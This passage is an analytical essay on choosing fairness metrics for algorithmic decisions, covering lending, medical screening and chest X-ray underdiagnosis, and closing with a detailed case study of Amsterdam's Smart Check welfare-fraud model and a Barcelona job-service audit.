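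*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) describes a lending policy based on this idea. The bank gives up some profit to lend more to the disadvantaged group but avoids lending to people who are unlikely to benefit, so that the group's average credit score rises as much as possible. But a credit score is a narrow measure of benefit, because it leaves out what the borrower did with the money.

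Refusals can also distort the FNR over time. If a refusal damages an applicant's finances more than a default would, a bank that refuses more people may later have fewer false negatives, because some of the people it refused are no longer creditworthy. Valdrighi and his co-authors warn that policies that harm applicants then score better on this measure.

### The profit kept under each criterion

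Hardt and his co-authors compared several criteria in 2016, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They divided people into four racial groups and counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They then found the most profitable lending rule for each criterion.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs, chosen only for profit | 100% |
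| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity (equal FNR) | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds (equal FNR and FPR) | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity (equal approval rates) | 69.8% |

With a single cutoff, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity removed it and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did.

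Equalised odds cost the bank nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups. To equalise both error rates, the bank has to lower its accuracy for every group to that of the group it predicts worst, partly by deciding some cases at random. This makes it slightly harder for good borrowers in every group to get a loan.

Under equal opportunity, the bank can keep its better accuracy for white applicants, but it also gives more loans to minority applicants who will default. Hardt and his co-authors defend this on the grounds that the bank loses money when it predicts poorly and so has a reason to improve its predictions. But the profit figures leave out the defaulters' own losses. The figures also depend on the choice of label. At a commonly used cutoff, 18 percent of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default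 on a new loan was only about 2 percent.

A bank cannot tell what causes a gap in FNR from the gap alone. The same paper shows this with two imaginary populations. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly, while in the other it uses only a relevant fact, such as income, that differs between the groups. The scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint statistics in both populations, so no test based only on them can tell the two apart. To find the cause, the bank has to examine what its model uses and why that predicts repayment.

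### Do unequal costs support separation?

Kozodoi and his co-authors recommend separation for credit scoring because the two types of error have unequal costs. They reject independence because, when default rates differ between groups, it can lead banks to lend to people who cannot repay. They reject sufficiency because ordinary training tends to produce it anyway, and because a bank can satisfy it while refusing good borrowers in one group more often than in another.

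Unequal error costs are a weak argument for separation, which requires equal FNR and equal FPR across groups whatever the costs. A bank that considered one error far worse would have more reason to equalise only that error's rate. The better argument is that both errors can seriously harm applicants, so neither rate is safe to ignore. The paper comes close to this argument when it says separation would not suit decisions in which everyone prefers the same outcome, such as college admission.

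The researchers also tested eight methods of making credit models fairer on seven datasets, which ranged from 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. They compared people under 25 with older people. Bringing the gap in error rates below 0.2 cost an average of 4.91 percent of profit, and eliminating the gap cost more than 35 percent. The method that Hardt and his co-authors had designed to equalise error rates reduced profit by 60 percent on average and left the gap 11 percent larger than in the unadjusted model.

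A gap just under 0.2 is still large, because a bank could refuse nearly 30 percent of good young borrowers and 10 percent of good older ones. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the five people who chose equalised odds for foreign workers would tolerate an average gap of only 3.2 percent.

The paper's measure of separation has a more serious flaw, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out:

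½ × |(FPR of the young − FPR of the old) + (FNR of the old − FNR of the young)|.

Suppose a bank refuses 20 percent of good young applicants and 10 percent of good older applicants, and lends to 40 percent of young defaulters and 30 percent of older defaulters. It makes both mistakes more often with young people, but the differences cancel in the formula, ½ × |0.10 − 0.10| = 0, and the result counts as perfect separation. The differences can easily cancel when a score is less accurate for one group, as the 2003 scores were.

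The flaw also helps explain why independence and separation had a rank correlation of 0.95 in the experiments. A group's approval rate combines the approval rates of its good borrowers and its defaulters, and the separation formula adds the gaps between groups in those same two rates. Both measures therefore largely reflect which group gets more loans, so their correlation is poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that a bank needs only one criterion. A bank should report the FNR gap and the FPR gap separately.

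The profit figures also need some caution because the formula counts each wrongful refusal twice. It subtracts the interest lost on refused good borrowers from the interest earned on the others, although the bank never received the lost interest.

#### Other ways to judge a lender

For small personal loans, Genovesi, Kleiner and colleagues instead recommend in *Standardizing fairness-evaluation procedures* that lenders regularly check whether approval rates are equal across groups among applicants who are alike in legitimate respects (conditional statistical parity). A bank can do this without knowing whether the people it refused would have repaid, which it would need to know to calculate the false negative rate (FNR).

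Genovesi and his co-authors would also explain the decision to applicants and remove inputs that could lead to discrimination. Four participants whom Luo and her co-authors left out of their main analysis similarly wanted the bank to judge everyone by their ability to repay and ignore characteristics such as gender.

Comparing approvals may not be enough if the bank also uses the score to set interest rates. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that most fairness metrics in credit scoring require a cutoff, so they assess the model together with a particular decision rule. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a 2022 mortgage study by Fuster and co-authors, which found that machine learning could expand credit overall while widening the gap in interest rates between racial groups. Equal FNRs would not reveal this gap, because an expensive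 loan and a cheap one both count as approvals. A bank that prices loans by risk should also compare the interest rates that good borrowers in each group pay.

### Why screening programmes compare missed cases

In medical screening, a positive prediction leads only to another examination, so missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. According to the 2025 review *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, researchers in clinical prediction most often define fairness as equal opportunity or equalised odds, both of which require equal false negative rates. Grazioso and colleagues note that equal selection rates rarely make sense because an illness can be more common in one group than in another.

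Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this reasoning explicit in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*. Treatment can delay kidney failure, and they predict which patients will progress to it. Black, Hispanic, Native American and Asian patients in the United States develop kidney failure more often than white patients. The researchers compare recall (one minus the false negative rate) across groups because the benefit of a diagnosis greatly exceeds its potential harm.

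Their method penalises the model during training when its recall for a group falls short of its recall for a reference group. On data from primary care practices across the country, it substantially reduced the disparities for several groups without an appreciable loss in overall fit. The weight on the penalty needs care because, at an extreme weight, the best solution would be to predict kidney failure for everyone in the penalised groups and for nobody in the reference group. The researchers avoid this by scoring each candidate weight on both accuracy and fairness.

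### When equal FNR misleads

Equal FNR is a poor guide if the follow-up is harmful. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, recommend more work on a measure called net benefit, which can be calculated for each group as

(1 − FNR) × *p* − FPR × (1 − *p*) × *w*,

where *p* is the share of the group with the disease and *w* is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people in each of two groups, with an FNR of 10 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in both.

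| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Cases found | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 180 | 196 |
| Net benefit if 49 false alarms offset one case found | 86 | 14 |
| Net benefit if 9 false alarms offset one case found | 70 | −4 |

The programme satisfies equalised odds. Both groups benefit if the follow-up is a simple blood test, but if it is a risky biopsy, screening does group B more harm than good, because the disease is too rare in that group to justify so many false alarms. The programme should check that net benefit is positive in every group rather than try to equalise it, since a group with less disease has less to gain from screening.

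Another problem is overdiagnosis, which means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient, such as a very slow-growing tumour. These cases count as successes when recall is calculated. Suppose 100 people in each group have tumours, of which 60 are dangerous. In one group the programme finds 30 of the dangerous tumours and all 40 harmless ones. In the other it finds all 60 dangerous tumours and 10 harmless ones. The FNR is 30 percent in both groups, but the programme misses half of the dangerous tumours in the first group and none in the second.

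Recall also doesn't measure urgency, which matters when treatment is scarce. If a hospital has 100 places for 400 patients in need, equal recall gives each group places for a quarter of its patients, even if patients in one group are far more likely to die waiting. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the choice of metric a policy choice because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

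### Missed disease on chest X-rays

The best-known study of unequal missed diagnoses is by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, with 707,626 images in total, and measured how often the models labelled an ill patient as healthy. (They call this a false positive rate, because their positive label is "no finding". In terms of disease, it is the FNR.)

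In the largest collection, 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, the model missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It also missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. Women also had a higher FNR than men in the Stanford collection and in the three collections combined. In the third collection, by contrast, the model missed disease more often in men and people over 80. That collection came from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses under study, and just 1 percent of the images were of people over 80.

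The pattern changed when errors were counted as a share of the patients the model cleared. In that group, women were less likely than men to be ill, and younger people were less likely than older people. Suppose a model raises no false alarms and misses 30 of the 100 ill patients among 1,000 young people, and 60 of the 600 ill patients among 1,000 older people. The FNR is 30 percent for the young and 10 percent for the old, but only 3 percent of the young patients it clears are ill, compared with 13 percent of the older ones. A doctor can therefore trust an all-clear more for a young patient, even though the model misses a larger share of the young patients who are ill.

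Groups in which the models missed more disease generally had fewer false alarms. The researchers conclude that the models leaned towards labelling people in these groups healthy, rather than simply being less accurate for them. A single threshold can produce the same pattern when disease is rarer in a group, as it was among people under 20, so the pattern does not prove that the model misjudged anyone's risk. The researchers still want equal FNRs in that case, because the missed patients go without care whatever the cause.

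The labels may also be wrong. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked its accuracy for each group. If doctors overlooked disease in some Black patients, the labels would list those patients as healthy, and the measured FNR would exclude them.

Newer models still have these gaps. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported tests of a model trained on both images and text. On the Boston X-rays, the model's rates of missed disease differed by around 20 percent between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms.

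A hospital could equalise the FNR by setting a separate threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and her co-authors warn that this may create large gaps in false alarms and requires the hospital to know each patient's group. Combining attributes also multiplies the number of thresholds, and some of the resulting groups are too small for a reliable estimate.

### Which metrics clinical researchers use and justify

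Matos and his co-authors searched the literature on clinical prediction from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. Researchers designed only 19 for health care, and 33 depend on a decision threshold, which is often arbitrary. Only one, net benefit by subgroup, measures whether using the model does patients more good than harm. The review found that many metrics lack a clear definition, a justification for their use or adequate testing.

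Matos and colleagues advise against reporting equalised odds as a single figure, because combining two error rates makes the result hard to interpret. In the credit-scoring formula, for example, the gaps between groups in the two error rates can cancel out. Matos and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality above all else.

Their review catalogues metrics but does not count how often researchers use each one. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites an analysis of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness metric, so most had no metric to justify. Most also did not examine performance across demographic groups.

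For an ordinary loan and an ordinary screening test, the evidence supports these starting points:

| | Lending | Medical screening |
|---|---|---|
| Action | granting a loan | offering a follow-up examination |
| Worse error | for the bank, usually lending to someone who defaults; for applicants, either error can do serious harm | missing a disease, if follow-up is safe and treatment works |
| People counted | applicants who would repay and, separately, applicants who would default | people who have the disease |
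| Criterion | separation within a stated tolerance, with the FNR and FPR gaps reported separately | equal FNR, with a positive net benefit in every group |
| Main doubt | the bank does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid | the labels may repeat diagnoses that doctors missed |

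## Testing the choice in use

The City of Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, and chose its fairness criterion by asking which mistake did the most harm. The city began designing the model in 2019, piloted it on real applications in 2023 and stopped the project that November.

Outsiders can follow the case in unusual detail because the city released the code and ran journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The journalists had to trust the totals the city sent back, but they saw no sign of tampering, and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this was the first remote audit of its kind that the newsroom knew of.

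### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

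Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first look at an application. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. It also hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after Smart Check flags an application: one employee checks whether it needs investigating, another investigates, and a third decides on the benefit.

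The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how each feature contributed to a score. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Its label recorded whether a case had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The label did not separate fraud from honest mistakes. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, warns that a poor definition of fraud can disadvantage a group whose members make more mistakes, for example because Dutch is not their first language.

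The past investigations were also a poor sample of applicants. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7 percent of new applications warrant an investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise the same. The odds at the threshold, 0.56/0.44, must then be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, so an application at the threshold has a 9 percent chance of needing investigation, not 56 percent. By the threshold formula, flagging people at 9 percent treats a needless investigation as about a tenth as bad as a missed case. A city mainly worried about needless investigations is unlikely to have chosen that ratio deliberately.

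### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city considered what happens to people it investigates without cause and decided to spread that burden evenly across groups. It therefore compared groups by their false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. It rejected the false discovery rate (FDR) because it thought this rate measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

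Lighthouse published four rates for the first version of the model, and the others can be calculated from them. Dividing the false positive share by the FPR gives the share of each group that did not need investigating. This was 17.68/43.88, or 40 percent, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70/25.86, or 53 percent, for Dutch applicants, so the base rates were 60 and 47 percent.

| Rate | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Higher for |
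|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | non-Dutch |
| FPR | 43.88% | 25.86% | non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | non-Dutch |
| FDR | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Base rate (derived) | 59.7% | 47.0% | non-Dutch |
| FNR (derived) | 40.8% | 55.6% | Dutch |
| FOR (derived) | 51.8% | 40.0% | non-Dutch |

Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, non-Dutch people were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch people to be flagged. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. If the city had chosen the false discovery rate (FDR) as its criterion, it would have concluded that the model was unfair to Dutch people.

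The disparity is smaller when measured by the false positive share (a ratio of 1.3) than by the FPR (1.7), because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group was labeled innocent. Even if the city had equalized its measure, the false positive share, at 13.7 percent in both groups, with base rates unchanged, the FPR would still have been 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones.

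Few ordinary applicants need investigating, so among them this difference between the two measures would mostly disappear. The choice between the false positive share and the FDR matters more, but the sample distorts that comparison as well. If 7 percent of each group needed investigating, and the FPR and FNR stayed as they were in the table, 91 percent of flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 89 percent of flags on Dutch applicants. The FDR, the only measure of false positives by which Dutch applicants were worse off, would then be higher for non-Dutch applicants too.

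### What the reweighting repaired

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts looked again at the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants.

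The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Positive cases counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one. Negative cases were weighted the other way round. For example, suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western people and 40 of the Western people have a positive label. Weighting the non-Western group's positive cases by 0.83 and its negative cases by 1.25 makes the group count as 50 positive and 50 negative cases. The reverse weights do the same for the Western group, so the model learns from data in which the two groups seem equally likely to need investigating.

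This method assumes that the groups are equal, an assumption the city could have defended if it distrusted its labels. But the method does not correct individual wrong labels or directly target the false positive share.

In tests, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap in FDR grew substantially, probably because the model now flagged non-Dutch people only on stronger evidence and Dutch people on weaker evidence, when flags on Dutch people had already been less reliable. Parents already had a higher FPR than people without children, and the reweighting widened that gap too.

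### Must closing one gap widen another?

The impossibility results do not mathematically guarantee these side effects. They prove that the gaps between groups cannot all close together without perfect prediction, but they do not rule out shrinking all of them. The results therefore do not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that, if groups have different base rates, reducing the gap in FPR will "invariably" increase the gap in FDR, in selection rates or in both.

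Suppose better information had halved the first model's false positives and false negatives in each group. The base rates would differ as much as before, but every gap would be smaller.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | With half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| FPR | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
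| FDR | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |
| FNR | 14.8 points | 7.4 points |
| FOR | 11.9 points | 5.8 points |

The city could have disproved the claim about FPR, FDR and selection rates even without better information. Clearing a fifth of the flagged non-Dutch applicants at random would have cut the gap in FPR from 18 to 9 percentage points and the gap in selection rates from 18 to 8, while leaving the FDR in each group unchanged on average. The city would also have missed more cases, and the gap in FOR would have widened.

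The loss to parents was not inevitable either. No theorem links the gap between nationalities to the gap between parents and other people. The reweighting changed how the model used its features, and nobody checked how this affected parents. This matters because a team that believes every fix must cause harm elsewhere has no reason to look for one that doesn't.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

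The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model between the spring and summer of 2023. (The sources give different start and end dates.) This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The disparities reversed, with women 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse, the model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigating than those flagged by caseworkers.

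The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on its project page. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive, but it gives no figures. Lighthouse's account is better supported because it rests on confusion matrices that the city supplied. Lighthouse also states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center's story, however, a human reviewed the same applications.

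Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023, and the council agreed the following April. The stated reason was that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimates that it spent 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

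Some objections to the project did not depend on which error rate the city equalised. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop because it considered the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and other variables in response but carried on. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, argued in November 2023 that nobody had shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

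When the city stopped, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, so stopping did not remove unequal treatment. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI again to assess welfare applicants. After the story appeared, a spokesperson said that the city's analysis of bias had not covered whether applicants had children.

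### What the criterion explains

The city's choice of the false positive share explains which disparity it noticed in the first model and why it accepted a wider gap in FDR, but not why the pilot failed. The pilot's disparities appeared in the measure the city had chosen, so a different criterion would have changed the size of the gap the city saw but would not have made the model more accurate.

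The threshold is the best explanation for the rise in investigations. The model had learned from data in which positive cases were far too common, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks raising the threshold would easily fix this. It finds the reversal harder to explain, although the two problems may be connected. A higher threshold removes people who score just below it, and if one group has more of them, the gap changes too.

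Different base rates in the labels explain much of the disparity in the first model. With equal precision and recall, base rates of 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch applicants would have made the FPR 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, close to the observed 1.70. But these were the base rates among people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker evidence, as the city's test of the old process suggests, more of the investigated Dutch applicants would have been innocent. The records would then have made non-Dutch people look riskier than they were, and the model would have learned to link features connected with nationality to higher risk.

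The same mechanism could explain the reversal. The reweighting was tuned to one set of records, while the pilot covered everyone who applied in a few months of 2023. If the difference between the groups was smaller among these applicants than in the records, the correction would have been too strong and shifted the errors onto Dutch applicants. This is a conjecture, but part of it could be checked by comparing the groups' base rates in the confusion matrices Lighthouse Reports published for the training data and the pilot. Some of the reversal may also have been chance.

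### A tolerance and enough cases to test it

No test can rule out discrimination with certainty, and a city's caseworkers would fail that standard too. A city can instead decide before the test how large a gap it would accept, in which rate and between which groups. Amsterdam's executive moved in this direction only after the Smart Check pilot had ended. In its October 2023 reply to the municipal audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), it agreed to take decisions about the fairness of algorithms itself and to discuss with the council how much certainty to seek about bias.

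A tolerance is useful only if there are enough cases to test it. Suppose a pilot includes 200 innocent people from each of two groups, and the model flags 20 percent of one and 26 percent of the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.26 × 0.74/200) = 0.042.

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 8.2 percentage points, on either side of the observed gap of 6 points. The true gap could therefore be anything from 14 points against the second group to 2 points against the first. A city that tolerates a gap of up to 5 points could not tell whether the model had passed.

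The number of cases the city needs depends on how close the gap is to the tolerance. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how hospitals and call centres choose among policies using limited simulations or pilots. It finds that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the distance between the actual gap and the tolerance. In the example, the gap of 6 points is 4 points above a tolerance of 2, so about 850 innocent people in each group would be enough for the interval to exclude the tolerance. A tolerance of 5 points would reduce the distance to 1 point and raise the required sample to about 13,500 in each group. Liu and colleagues conclude that an organisation should choose its metric, tolerance and sample size together. A city would be wrong to pick a loose tolerance just because it is easier to test, but one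 that can obtain only 1,600 cases should know in advance which questions it can answer with them.

The same arithmetic helps to judge the pilot. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher. The gap would be 2.2 points, plus or minus 3.1, so it could be chance. If the rates were instead 20 and 24.4 percent, the gap would be 4.4 points, plus or minus 4.1, a range that only just excludes zero. The city may therefore be right to call the difference between men and women "inconclusive", even though the alderman spoke of "enormous bias".

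Large samples create the opposite problem. Weerts notes that with thousands of cases per group, even a difference of 0.1 percentage points in selection rates can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that a gap matters. The city can deal with both problems by comparing the whole interval with a tolerance. The model passes if the interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if it lies outside. If the interval crosses the limit, the city should collect more cases without consequences for applicants, as it did with the applications from 2021 and 2022.

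### Several rates and overlapping groups

Testing a single rate would have hidden much of what happened to Smart Check. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, and all of them compared selection rates and, where possible, error rates. Weerts also reports that practitioners tend to look at the raw rates for each group rather than one summary score, which is hard to interpret. A team can follow this practice and still give one rate priority, by applying the tolerance to that rate and treating a large change in any other as a reason to investigate.

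Choosing which groups to compare needs as much thought as choosing which rates to compare. De Zwart warned the city that a model could treat people with a migration background fairly on the whole and still discriminate against the women among them. The next table shows how this can happen with 400 innocent applicants.

| | Men flagged | Women flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20% |
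| Non-Dutch | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Dutch women and non-Dutch men are wrongly flagged three times as often as Dutch men and non-Dutch women. But an auditor who compared men with women, and then Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, would find no disparity.

Checking every combination makes the results less reliable, because the groups get smaller and the comparisons more numerous. With 100 innocent people per group instead of 200, the margin in the earlier example grows from 8 to 12 points. If a team makes eight independent comparisons at the 95 percent level, it has about a one in three chance of finding a "significant" gap where none exists. It makes sense to name the most important combinations beforehand, using the harm table, and to treat any others as leads to check on new data. Parents would have been an obvious group to name in Amsterdam, because an earlier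 scoring system there had counted parenthood as a risk factor.

Galdón-Clavell (2026) reports a comparable case in *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's job service, whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The auditors found a different pattern when they broke down the shortlists.

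| Candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Jobs paying 15,000 to 24,000 euros | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The last three ratios fall below 0.8, the audit's benchmark, which comes from the American four-fifths rule. They are close enough to 0.8 to need some caution, particularly because one person can appear in many pairings, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the audit, non-binary candidates were also shortlisted less than a third as often as men. That estimate is based on 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist, and Galdón-Clavell treats it as indicative only.

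These are all selection rates. The data the auditors received did not cover candidates' qualifications, and the service did not systematically learn what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer, so the auditors could not calculate an FPR or an FNR. The audit cannot show whether women were wrongly passed over, or whether the platform, the staff or the candidate pool caused the gaps.

### Monitoring after launch

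Smart Check passed its test on applications from 2021 and 2022 but failed on those from 2023, so a good result before launch is not enough. The Barcelona audit found a change in the other direction, with the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrinking from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the service had no record of anyone retraining the system or trying to correct it. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18 to 9 percent. That fall alone would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, so their relative chances probably improved as well.

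Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous evaluation alongside periodic audits. For a system like Smart Check, this would mean recalculating the chosen rate for each group at fixed intervals and comparing it with the tolerance. To estimate the FNR, the city would also need labels for people whom the model did not flag. Experts could provide these by reviewing a random sample of those people's applications on paper.

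The city should also have kept part of the old process running during the pilot, so that it could compare the model with caseworkers handling the same applicants in the same months. It should have decided beforehand who could suspend the model if a rate crossed the limit, and whether that person would then raise the threshold, retrain the model or end the project. No such rule had been agreed when the team asked for another year and the alderman stopped the pilot.

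### A written record of the reasons

In its 2022 handbook, the City of Amsterdam tells developers to document their work and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs. The city documented more than most organisations do, but its documentation still had gaps. When it repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its report on bias by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same.

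Barcelona's job service had recorded far less. Its staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, which search terms they used or why they left someone off a shortlist. Gender was missing from 24 percent of the records. The platform's owner did not reveal how the platform ranked candidates, so the service could not have explained a disparity even if it had noticed one.

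A useful record has to cover the choice of criterion as well as the code. In Amsterdam's case, it would explain what made an application "investigation worthy", why the city preferred the false positive share to the FDR, which groups it compared and which it left out, how large a gap it would accept, and who approved each decision. It would also include the results, even unwelcome ones. The city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists more equal treatment among the model's advantages. The entry describes the pilot as if it were still going on and gives no results, so residents cannot learn from it why the city gave up the model.
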